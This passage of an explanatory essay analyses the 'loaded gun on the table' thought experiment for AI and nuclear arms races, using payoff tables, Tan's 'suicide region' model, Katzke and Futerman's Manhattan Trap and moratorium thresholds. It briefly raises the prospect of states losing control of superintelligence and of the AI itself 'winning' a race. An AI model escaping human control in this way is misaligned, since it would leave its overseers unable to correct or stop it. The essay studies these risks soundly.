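# The loaded gun on the table: why rivals seize or leave a dangerous technology, and how long restraint can last

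## The thought experiment and what it assumes

In the loaded gun thought experiment, a gun lies on a table within reach of several rivals, and nobody has picked it up yet. Every rival would prefer that nobody ever did, but each worries that another will, and whoever picks it up first takes a risk. The rivals stand for states, armies or companies. The gun stands for a weapon or technology that would give its owner power over the others but might also go off by accident. Writers apply this reasoning to nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), although AI fits it loosely. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon.

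### The room and the people in it

Four people who distrust one another sit around a table in a locked room. A loaded gun lies in the middle, an arm's length from each of them. The gun is old and shoddy, and may fire when someone lifts it or burst in their hand. A gas cylinder stands in the corner, so a stray bullet could blow up the room. There are no police or courts to stop or punish anyone who grabs the gun. Because the room is locked, even someone who wants nothing to do with the gun has to stay within its range.

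At every moment, each person can either seize the gun before the others do or show restraint by leaving it on the table. Restraint is always provisional, since someone who has left the gun alone for an hour can still grab it in the next minute. Seizing it is much harder to undo, because even if the holder puts the gun back, the other three now know what that person is willing to do.

All four most want the gun to stay on the table for good. Their second choice is to hold it themselves, and their last is for somebody else to hold it. But each person controls only their own hand, and the outcome also depends on the other three, so someone who sincerely prefers that nobody hold the gun may still reach for it because they believe a rival is about to. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the version of this reasoning that is common in disputes over AI: if we don't build it, they will.

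Searches under many wordings have not found the text that first used this image. A similar exercise is *The Gun Game*, an unsigned and undated group activity in which a toy gun lies in the middle of a circle and each player represents ten million settlers on a new planet. The players have twenty minutes to decide who should have the gun. It stands for the authority of government and is perfectly reliable, so the exercise is about who ought to rule. One point in its rules also applies to the gun on the table: the holder never has to fire. A person with the only gun can give orders, extort money or remake the group's way of life by threat alone. The rivals at the table therefore fear a gun in another's hand even if they are sure it will never be fired.

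### Three dangers for whoever holds it

The gun could injure only its holder, it could kill everyone in the room, or picking it up could turn everyone else against the person who did so. People tend to group these dangers together as "risk", but each affects behaviour differently.

In the first case, the gun has a one-in-ten chance of bursting and injuring whoever holds it. Anyone who seizes it accepts that risk, and anyone who leaves it alone avoids the risk, whatever the others do. The risk is a dependable deterrent because the person who decides to seize the gun is also the person who may get hurt. A rival may even hope that someone else will try and fail.

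If the same one-in-ten accident instead sets off the gas cylinder, it harms all rivals alike, whoever caused it. In such a shared catastrophe, restraint protects a person only to the extent that the others hold back too. Someone who is certain that a rival will otherwise take the gun faces a 10 per cent risk either way, while someone who puts the chance of that at one half faces 10 per cent by taking the gun and 5 per cent by leaving it. So a far worse accident can deter less than a burst barrel would, at least among people who expect each other to take the gun, and someone who believes they would handle the gun more safely than a rival may conclude that seizing it makes everyone safer. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary on AI and deterrence, uses the term "suicide region" for this state of mind and attributes it to Washington and Beijing: both understand that the technology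 is unsafe, but both fear the other side getting it first even more. That is a strong claim about what two governments believe, and the arithmetic requires only that each side believes the other thinks this way.

A weapon that goes off when nobody wants it to is a familiar idea in writing on nuclear arms. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) satirizes the world's arsenals as one enormously expensive device that can go off spontaneously. The device contains roughly 16,000 hydrogen bombs, about 4,000 of them on hair-trigger alert.

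The danger of becoming a target comes from the other people rather than the gun, so it would remain even if the gun were flawless. If the rivals carry knives, they have to strike before someone gets a firm grip on the gun, because afterward a knife is useless. The better the weapon, the stronger the case for stabbing early. In international politics the equivalent is preventive war, an attack on a state before it grows too strong to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with this possibility for the United States, whose adversaries might come to think that it was on track to acquire overwhelming power through AI. The danger begins when others think someone is about to have the weapon, even if it doesn't exist yet and that person hasn't reached for it.

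### Some vocabulary

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* stresses that such choices can produce an outcome that nobody involved intended. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls any decision problem of this kind a "game" and the people in it "players".

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. CEMC (2021), in a lesson for secondary-school pupils, uses rock-paper-scissors to show how to read a table of payoffs. Rose picks a row, Colin picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet lists Rose's payoff first and Colin's second.

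| | Colin: rock | Colin: paper | Colin: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rose: rock** | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| **Rose: paper** | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| **Rose: scissors** | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

When luck affects the outcome, players calculate an expected payoff by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A driver who skips a parking charge of 5 and runs a one-in-ten risk of a fine of 40 saves 5 and loses 4 on average, so the expected payoff is 1. The gun's unreliability is included in the same way. But the payoffs have to measure how much people care about what they win or lose, which can differ a good deal from its size. In a passage on Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks that a state will typically refuse to risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of a tenfold expansion. On average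 that gamble leaves the state with as much land as before, but states refuse it because the harm of losing everything outweighs the benefit of a larger empire.

A player's best reply is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others choose. In rock paper scissors, the best reply to rock is paper. If everyone else drives on the left, the best reply is to drive on the left too.

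An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. No cell of the rock-paper-scissors table is an equilibrium. If Rose shows rock and Colin shows scissors, Colin would rather have shown paper, in which case Rose would rather have shown scissors, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both to pick at random with equal chances. An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. When the front rows at a concert stand up, the people behind must stand to see, and soon the whole hall is standing with no better view than before, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. The equilibria in the gun room depend on the payoffs, and different payoffs turn it into different games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken.

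A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from acting before the others. The first driver to reach the last parking space has one. Moving early does not always help, though. A player who shows a hand first in rock-paper-scissors is sure to lose to an alert opponent. Duels fall between these two cases. A post at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) analyses two duellists who have one bullet each and must decide whether to shoot first or wait. An early shot may win, but a duellist who misses faces an opponent who still has a bullet. The advantage of reaching an unreliable gun first likewise depends on how often the gun works.

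A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. Late in a game of Monopoly, for example, one player may own so many hotels that the others cannot win, however lucky their rolls. Most first-mover advantages are much weaker, like that of the first bakery on a street, which does well until another opens.

### What the answer depends on

The room with four people and a loaded gun is only one version of the experiment. Changing any of several facts about it would change the advice one would give to the people in it.

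Restraint depends partly on how many people are at the table. With two, each has a single opponent to read, and if the gun disappears, each knows who has it. With ten, each person needs the nine others to stay calm, and the most nervous of them can end the restraint for everyone by taking the gun.

It also matters whether the rivals' hands are visible. If all hands are on the table, everyone can see that the others are holding back, and a sudden movement gives some warning. That warning helps if there is time to catch the arm of whoever moves. If there is only time to grab the gun, a meaningless twitch may start the rush that everyone fears. Hands under the table are worse in a different way, because no one can tell restraint from preparation.

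The strict version of the thought experiment rules out destroying the gun or locking it away. Allowing either helps less than one might expect. A person who picks up the gun to destroy it looks, for the first second or two, just like a person who picks it up to use it. A safe works only if nobody can build a second gun. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that, in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let people develop superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, on widely accessible hardware. A safe would then only delay a second gun, though the delay may still be worthwhile.

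The thought experiment perhaps depends most on whether one shot settles everything. If the first person to hold the gun gains a decisive strategic advantage, coming second is a disaster and waiting is very dangerous, but if the others can duck, shoot back later or find weapons of their own, coming second is a setback. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position sufficient for complete world domination. It adds that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to threaten destruction, since the holder may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. People disagree about whether even the atomic bomb met this standard. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in its first year with the bomb. Another answered that the Soviet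 Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Neither reader can prove the point, but the exchange shows how easily someone can mistake a terrible weapon for a decisive one, and a rival who makes that mistake has as much reason to seize the gun as one who is right.

Last, the thought experiment assumes that people know whether the gun is loaded. They may reach for an empty gun or ignore a loaded one. In *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times profile of Bostrom, Thornhill (2016) repeats a story about nuclear power told by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from the atom as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard worked out in principle how to do it. People may also know that the gun is loaded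 without knowing that it is unsafe, and the person most tempted to seize it is someone who believes it is powerful but doubts that it is defective.

A Time essay on the AI race treats several of these facts as open questions, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster, and how much the danger rises when more parties speed up. Somebody can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself, in which case a party that rushes can end up worse off.

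### The long-term future, and Bostrom's children

Writers on the long-term future care about the gun room because in some versions nobody recovers, whereas the losers of most quarrels over weapons, or their grandchildren, can. Bostrom told Thornhill that humanity has suffered earthquakes, wars and plagues but has never yet "permanently destroyed the entire future". He reasons that such a catastrophe would prevent all the lives that might have come later, which far outnumber those alive now, so even a remote chance of it deserves serious effort. The argument depends on giving weight to people who do not yet exist, but someone who rejects that still has a reason to worry about a shared catastrophe, since it would also kill the living.

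In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom extends the concern from one weapon to technology in general. A world is vulnerable, roughly, if there is some level of technological development at which civilisation almost certainly gets devastated. His examples include biological tools that let people with basic training kill millions, and military technologies that set off arms races in which whoever strikes first has a decisive advantage. The gun room belongs with the arms races. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe distinguish two kinds of dangerous invention. Some are dangerous because a few people would use them out of revenge or delusion. Others give powerful and otherwise sensible actors strong incentives to cause mass destruction. For example, if a nuclear first strike were safe for the attacker, mutual fear could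 be enough to start a war.

Bostrom's own best-known image is different. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A single child could put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and fetch an adult. But in the passage quoted on Goodreads, there are many children, each with an independent trigger, and "some little idiot" is bound to press the button to see what happens. *Book review*, on Calum Chace's website, quotes Bostrom as saying that no grown-up is in sight. He then urges people to put all their resourcefulness into solving the problem.

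Both pictures have many people, an unstable device and nobody in charge. Bostrom's children are in danger because they are curious and immature, so wiser children would be safe. But the people around the table may be entirely sensible and still reach for the gun, because each has to allow for what the others might do. Seizing makes sense, if it ever does, only for an object like the gun, because one person can hold the only gun and keep the rest away from it. A child who grips one trigger doesn't stop the other children from using theirs, and no child gains power over its playmates by setting off the bomb.

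## When seizing pays and when restraint pays

A small table of payoffs can show when seizing the gun is the better choice. The two rivals are Rose and Colin, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Each either reaches for the gun or waits, without knowing what the other has decided.

### Building the payoff table

Seizing the gun safely is worth 1 to Rose or Colin, and losing it to the rival is worth −1. If neither touches it, each gets 0.2. If it explodes, both get −10. These numbers are made up, but their proportions matter later. For instance, an explosion is ten times as bad as living under an armed rival. Seizing a perfectly reliable gun is also worth more than leaving it on the table, so if Rose and Colin would rather leave it alone, the reason is the risk of an accident.

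Let p be the chance of catastrophe if only one rival reaches for the gun, and q the chance if both do. If both reach and there is no catastrophe, each is equally likely to get the gun.

If Rose reaches and Colin waits, she gets 1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, so her expected payoff is 1 − 11p. If Colin reaches while she waits, she gets −1 with probability 1 − p and −10 with probability p, for an expected payoff of −1 − 9p. If both reach, her equal chances of winning and losing the gun cancel out, so her expected payoff is −10q, from the risk of an explosion. Colin's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

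| Rose's payoff | Colin waits | Colin reaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose waits** | 0.2 | −1 − 9p |
| **Rose reaches** | 1 − 11p | −10q |

Rose finds her best reply by comparing the two entries in a column. If Colin waits, she does better by reaching when 1 − 11p is more than 0.2, so when the risk p is below about 7.3 per cent. If Colin reaches, she does better by joining him when q is below 0.1 + 0.9p. Which game they are playing therefore depends on the risks.

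| Risk of catastrophe | Both wait | Rose reaches alone | Rose waits, Colin reaches | Both reach | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 5%, q = 5% | 0.2 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| p = 10%, q = 10% | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −1 | Trust dilemma |
| p = 5%, q = 20% | 0.2 | 0.45 | −1.45 | −2 | Chicken |
| p = 10%, q = 20% | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.9 | −2 | Waiting is always best |

### Four games from one table

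When both risks are 5 per cent, Rose and Colin are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which reaching is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both do better if both wait than if both reach. Rose does 0.25 better by reaching than by waiting if Colin waits, and 0.95 better if he reaches. The same is true for Colin, so both reach and each ends up with −0.5 instead of the 0.2 they would have had by waiting. Promising to wait wouldn't help, because each would do better by breaking the promise even if certain that the other would keep it.

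Doubling both risks to 10 per cent produces a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it is sure enough that the other will show restraint too. Reaching alone is now worth −0.1, so Rose would rather wait if Colin waits. If he reaches, she is still better off reaching too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both reach, and which one they end up in depends on trust. By waiting, Rose gains 0.3 if Colin waits and loses 0.9 if he reaches. The possible loss is three times the possible gain, so she should wait only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that he will. If she is only 70 per cent sure, she should reach. Colin makes the same calculation about her, so doubt on one side can spread to the other.

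If one person can pick up the gun at a 5 per cent risk, but the risk rises to 20 per cent if both reach for it, the game is chicken, as when two drivers speed toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Rose wants to reach if Colin waits and to wait if he reaches. In each of the two stable outcomes, one person takes the gun and the other lets them. Both would like to be the one who takes it, so each gains by looking determined. In another equilibrium, each reaches with a probability of about 31 per cent, so someone reaches slightly more than half the time and both reach about one time in ten.

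If the risk is 10 per cent when one person reaches for the gun and 20 per cent when both do, Rose should wait whatever Colin does. Even if she knows he is reaching, joining in would add more danger than an even chance at the gun is worth. Game theorists call this harmony, but here it is fragile. When Colin reaches, Rose gets −1.9 by waiting and −2 by joining in, so a scramble risk of 18 per cent instead of 20 would put them back in a trust dilemma.

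### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter anyone

It seems natural that people would leave the gun alone if the possible explosion were bad enough. To check this, write D for the harm the catastrophe does to each person, which has been 10 so far. If Colin is certain to reach, Rose's gain from reaching rather than waiting is

(1 − p) − (q − p)D.

The first term is her better chance of getting the gun, and the second is the extra danger she creates by joining in. If p and q are equal, joining in adds no danger, so D drops out and she can affect only who holds the gun if the room survives. At a 10 per cent risk, making the catastrophe a hundred times worse changes her payoff from −1 to −100 if she reaches, and from −1.9 to −100.9 if she waits, so reaching is still better by 0.9.

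A scramble may be more dangerous than a single attempt, because people who wrestle over a gun may set it off and developers who race each other may skip tests. If so, the size of the catastrophe, D, affects the choice again. When a single attempt carries a 5 per cent risk and a scramble carries 20 per cent, waiting is better than joining a rival who reaches for the gun if D is greater than about 6.3. The risk also rises if each rival builds a separate device. Two devices that each have an independent 10 per cent chance of destroying everything have a 19 per cent chance between them, and with the payoffs above, Rose is then indifferent between joining Colin and waiting.

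D also matters whenever Colin might wait, because an untouched gun can't explode. With equal risks, Rose waits only if her confidence that Colin will wait is above (1 − p) / (0.2 + pD). At a 10 per cent risk, this threshold is 75 per cent when D is 10, about 41 per cent when D is 20, and only 9 per cent when D is 100. So a worse catastrophe makes restraint much easier, unless a player is sure the rival will seize the gun, in which case it makes no difference.

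### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds on this cancellation in its theory of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. The paper draws on the finance literature about real options, which studies the value of being able to delay an irreversible investment. The standard result there is that large and uncertain losses encourage firms to wait, but it assumes that a firm that stays out stays safe.

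In the model, two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and goes safely with probability π. If it goes wrong, both states suffer a loss of D. The state that comes second receives a share S of the value, which the model sets close to zero because the winner is supposed to dominate everything. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state should therefore deploy if V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π). But deploying is better than nobody deploying only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". Inside it, each state deploys even though it expects to lose, because it expects to lose more by coming second.

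Suppose deployment costs 1, is 90 per cent safe, and could do harm of 100, and that the winner takes everything. A state will then deploy once the AGI is worth 1.1, although the danger is only worth accepting at 12.2 or more. If the possible harm doubles to 200, the state still deploys at 1.1, but the value needed to justify the danger rises to 23.3. A worse potential catastrophe therefore widens the range of values at which states rush to deploy at an expected loss. In the gun room, a 10 per cent risk puts Rose in the same position, because she expects −0.1 if she gets the gun first and −1.9 if Colin does.

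If both sides can retaliate, a state that holds back from a nuclear first strike normally survives, whereas holding back in Tan's AGI race gives no such protection. The risk of nuclear catastrophe therefore counts only against attacking, so a more destructive war makes an attack less attractive.

The Lowy Institute's commentary goes further than the argument supports when it concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk. A state in the suicide region can ignore D when choosing between first and second place, but D still gives it a strong reason to want an arrangement under which neither side deploys. D also cancels only if π is the same in both lines, which assumes that the rival, if allowed to go first, would deploy just as soon and just as unsafely. If the rival needed another year and spent part of it on safety research, coming second would be less dangerous and D would again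 be a reason to wait.

Unequal safety can also have the opposite effect. If a state believes it is more careful than its rival, a larger D gives it more reason to hurry. When the winner takes all, that belief raises the benefit of going first by D times the supposed difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If Rose thinks she has a 5 per cent chance of causing an explosion and Colin 10 per cent, the premium is 0.5 when D is 10 and 5 when D is 100. The people most afraid of the catastrophe then have the strongest reason to race. Colin may also believe that he is the safer one, but at most one of them can be right. The paper finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who founded xAI.

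Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that people survive, would not slow the race by itself. It would raise everyone's estimate of D, which has already cancelled out, and rivals who each trusted only themselves would speed up. The prediction holds only if the rival is certain to go ahead. In a trust dilemma, the same accident would make each side willing to wait with less confidence that the other would wait too.

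#### Making the holder pay, or share

Since the shared part of the danger cancels out, one remedy is to add a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys. Tan proposes that anyone deploying an AGI first put up money, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe's harm, D, once for each. In the model, a private penalty of 2D makes the leader as cautious as that planner.

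The paper concedes that no state or company could put up twice the cost of global ruin. It recommends the penalty mainly for accidents that are severe but survivable, and points out that a smaller deposit would still make states wait longer. The penalty may also be larger than the proposal needs. The equation charges it only if the accident happens, while the scheme described in the text takes the deposit for any uncertified deployment, and a penalty that is certain can be smaller. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, a deposit of 0.2D would have the same effect as a 2D penalty charged only after an accident. Even that might not stop a leader who thinks ruling the world is worth the money.

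The other remedy is to make coming second less bad. As the follower's share S approaches one half, the value at which a state will rush to deploy rises without limit. In the example above, with a possible harm of 100, the follower would need about 48 per cent of the benefits for the race to be as slow as the planner would like. Tan suggests a treaty modelled on the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for redistributing extraordinary profits from AI. Such a treaty would change the part of the payoff that doesn't cancel. But profits are easier to divide than military dominance, and the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming strong enough to break it.

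### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, quotes his reasons for thinking a safety treaty "fanciful". If the American and Chinese governments took advanced AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers, he argues, they would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. A country that fell months behind might stay behind for good. Any agreement would therefore be unstable, because a breakout, a quick move from apparent compliance to possessing the technology, would be too easy and too tempting. He adds that countries have struggled to make even climate treaties work, though those look far easier.

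The essay also answers Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who argues that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. He says a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if safety researchers are right about AGI, building it is the same as using it. A country that held back would then have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent.

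In reply, the essay separates building nuclear weapons from using them. Suppose a country loses 1 by building them but can then take 2 from an unarmed rival. A country that builds alone gets 1 and its rival gets −2, while if both build, each gets −1. These payoffs make building a prisoner's dilemma. Launching is a trust dilemma if both sides can retaliate. In the essay's example, a country gets 0 if nobody fires and −2 if it fires first and suffers retaliation. If the other side fires, the country gets −5 by holding back and −4 by firing too. Neither side wants to start a war, but each would rather fire if it expects the other to. The essay argues that if building an AI is also firing it, as Ash maintains, the AI race resembles the launch decision.

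This calculation is similar to the one for the gun. Leaving AI unbuilt is worth 0, a safe victory is worth W, and doom is worth −D. Building alone beats mutual restraint only if the chance of doom is below a crossover of W / (W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10 per cent, and any higher risk makes the race a trust dilemma. The crossover is above 50 per cent only for someone who thinks doom is less bad than victory is good. In the gun room it is lower, at 7.3 per cent, because doom there is ten times as bad as victory is good and leaving the gun untouched is worth something.

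How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect this crossover, which depends only on whether one side would break an agreement that the other was keeping. But the worse losing would be, the more trust an agreement requires. If losing the gun to Colin were worth −3 to Rose instead of −1, a 10 per cent risk would still give a trust dilemma, but she would have to be 86 per cent sure that Colin would keep the agreement, instead of 75 per cent. Aschenbrenner worries about both the incentive to race and the fear that others will act on it, and the essay's arithmetic removes only the incentive. According to the essay, the hard part of a treaty would be verification and assurance.

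It is hard to tell whether the people in charge are above the crossover. The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more, while Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. A 10 per cent chance is enough to put them above the crossover if doom is ten times as bad as victory is good, but not if it is five times as bad. One commenter on the essay said someone who expects AI to cure ageing may put an enormous value on building it quickly. The essay's author thought company heads might reason this way but government officials mostly don't.

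Companies and governments say they are racing and behave as if they were, but people can compete hard for a prize that is bad for whoever wins it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast may not be good for these companies and governments, even on purely selfish grounds.

### What else the winner risks

A state that tries to build superintelligence first risks more than an accident. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. These two beliefs make racing attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply three great dangers for whoever races.

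The first danger is preventive war. A rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The racing state could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, in which case they wouldn't be racing; if it could keep the project secret, which would be hard for a project of that size; or if its rivals expected to win, in which case they would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

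The second is losing control of the AI. A state can gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improves so fast that rivals have no time to respond, and that speed also leaves the state's own engineers little time to work out how to control it. If this is right, the risk rises with the prize, so nobody can put a high value on victory while assuming a low p. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is.

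The third danger is that winning the race might destroy the liberal democracy that the United States was racing to protect. The few people in charge of an AI that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower their own country's courts, parliament and voters.

The extra dangers matter because a state that cares only about its own survival may not fear human extinction much more than its own defeat. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb. Discussing the possibility that the first test would burn up the atmosphere, he said he would rather accept slavery under the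 Nazis than risk ending humanity.

This difference matters a great deal in the gun table. The payoffs used so far are closer to Compton's view, with catastrophe ten times as bad as defeat. If catastrophe were only as bad as defeat, at −1, reaching for the gun while Colin waited would be the better choice at any risk below 40 per cent. A government may judge the risk of loss of control alone to be lower than that. But with invented chances of 20 per cent for war, 10 per cent for loss of control and 20 per cent for domestic tyranny, the chance of at least one is about 42 per cent if the three are independent.

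Two of the three dangers also don't cancel out because, like the burst barrel, they fall on the state that races. A state that doesn't build superintelligence gives nobody a reason to bomb its data centres and doesn't create a small group at home with overwhelming power. One weakness of this argument is that the officials who would control the AI might not see their own power as a danger.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, and that they need less trust to cooperate when the gap between the outcomes of cooperation and racing is wider. If the gap is wide, even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough. Their illustrative table appears to contain an error. It gives 2 to a state that cooperates while its rival defects and 0 to the defector, which would make cooperation the best choice whatever the rival did. If those two numbers are swapped, the table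 matches their description, and a state should cooperate if it is at least 11 per cent sure that its rival will. The threshold is low because mutual cooperation has a payoff of 10 and every other payoff is 2 or less.

### Thresholds for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out how bad a loss of control must be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a loss of control does harm C to both states. W is the winner's advantage, so the winner takes everything when W = 1, and it makes no difference who wins when W = 0.

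A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses has none. The researchers take the 15 per cent from surveys of AI specialists, and admit that these estimates are very uncertain. Racing makes a state more likely to beat a rival that pauses, by an amount that depends on σ, the uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, a little extra speed nearly guarantees victory, and when it is large, speed matters less.

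For two equally capable states, the formulas in the appendix give these thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, pausing pays once C exceeds W(1 − e^(−B)) / 0.3 − 1.
- If the rival races, pausing pays once C exceeds 0.85W(e^B − 1) / 0.3 − 1.

B, the advantage from racing, equals 0.15/σ. The three combinations of W and σ that the researchers plot give the following values of C.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
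|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | above 0.8 | above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | above 0.8 | above 5.9 |

Below the lower threshold both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call "preemption". Between the thresholds they face a trust dilemma, and above the higher one both pause. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The payoffs from the gun room correspond to C = 4.5 on a scale where victory is 1 and defeat is 0. This value produces a trust dilemma in the first row of the table, but in the second row pausing is best whatever the rival does. The difference comes entirely from how far a burst of speed can decide the race.

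Unlike in Tan's model, the shared harm doesn't cancel here, because a state that pauses might still win, and would then win safely. With equal capabilities and σ = 0.1, a pausing state beats a racing one about 18 per cent of the time. Pausing therefore cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, which is equivalent to making q larger than p in the gun room.

The model tests a moratorium less directly than the title suggests, for two reasons. Even if both states pause, one of them still wins the race, so pausing is closer to building slowly and carefully than to leaving the technology alone. And although the researchers describe σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, one state or the other always succeeds in the equations. Modeling that doubt would require a possible outcome in which neither state succeeds.

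Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters and opinion polls from 2023 onwards, the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk signed by 28 countries, and the new government institutes for AI safety. This is good evidence of growing concern, but it doesn't show whether any government now values C at 1 or at 9. In the first row of the table, that value determines whether a government races, looks for a partner it can trust, or stops on its own.

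### Is the rival certain to race?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts from a prisoner's dilemma and changes its payoffs one at a time. The payoff numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| One actor's payoff | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
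| Doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race because it increases several independent risks, including nuclear war, and because laws and institutions adapt slowly. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. This is a reason to expect q to be larger than p.

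Racing alone brings less benefit because a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. On some scale of ability, an AI at step 30 might overwhelm a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29. Rivals who fall behind can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing stops being the dominant choice in the third row, but there it still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The trust dilemma appears only in the last row, where they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. Much of their case therefore depends on the claim that cooperation and perhaps deterrence are possible and bring benefits of their own.

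In every row, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races. They acknowledge this but decline to say whether a state should race if its rival were certain to race regardless, partly because extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. Instead, they reject the premise that the rival is certain to race. In 2025 they saw little government money going into the most advanced AI, researchers still moving between countries and leading laboratories, and many of the best models available for anyone to download. They also cite a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no good evidence that China was racing to AGI.

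The sources disagree about what the rival will do. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate by default, so a state can only choose between coming first and coming second. The essay and Katzke and Futerman assume the rival would also rather wait and might be persuaded to. At a 10 per cent risk, the gun table supports both views, because Rose should reach if Colin reaches, however terrible the explosion, and should wait if he waits.

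Two reports from RAND, an American research organisation, also fit this pattern. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon study the choice before a race has begun. According to Tan, they find that restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

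Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a rival's choice depends partly on one's own. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race and may convince it that an agreement is impossible, so expecting a rival to race can cause it to race. The gun table gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Rose needed to be 75 per cent sure that Colin would hold back, assuming her choice had no effect on his. If her reaching is certain to make him reach too, she can't take the gun unopposed, so waiting is better once she is 43 per cent sure that he will hold back if she does. This lower threshold applies only if Colin can see her reach and has time to react; otherwise she still needs to be 75 per cent sure.

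## How fear of the other side breaks restraint

In a trust dilemma, restraint can fail even if neither Rose nor Colin wants the gun. Each only has to suspect that the other might reach for it, and to know that the other has the same suspicion.

### Schelling and the burglar

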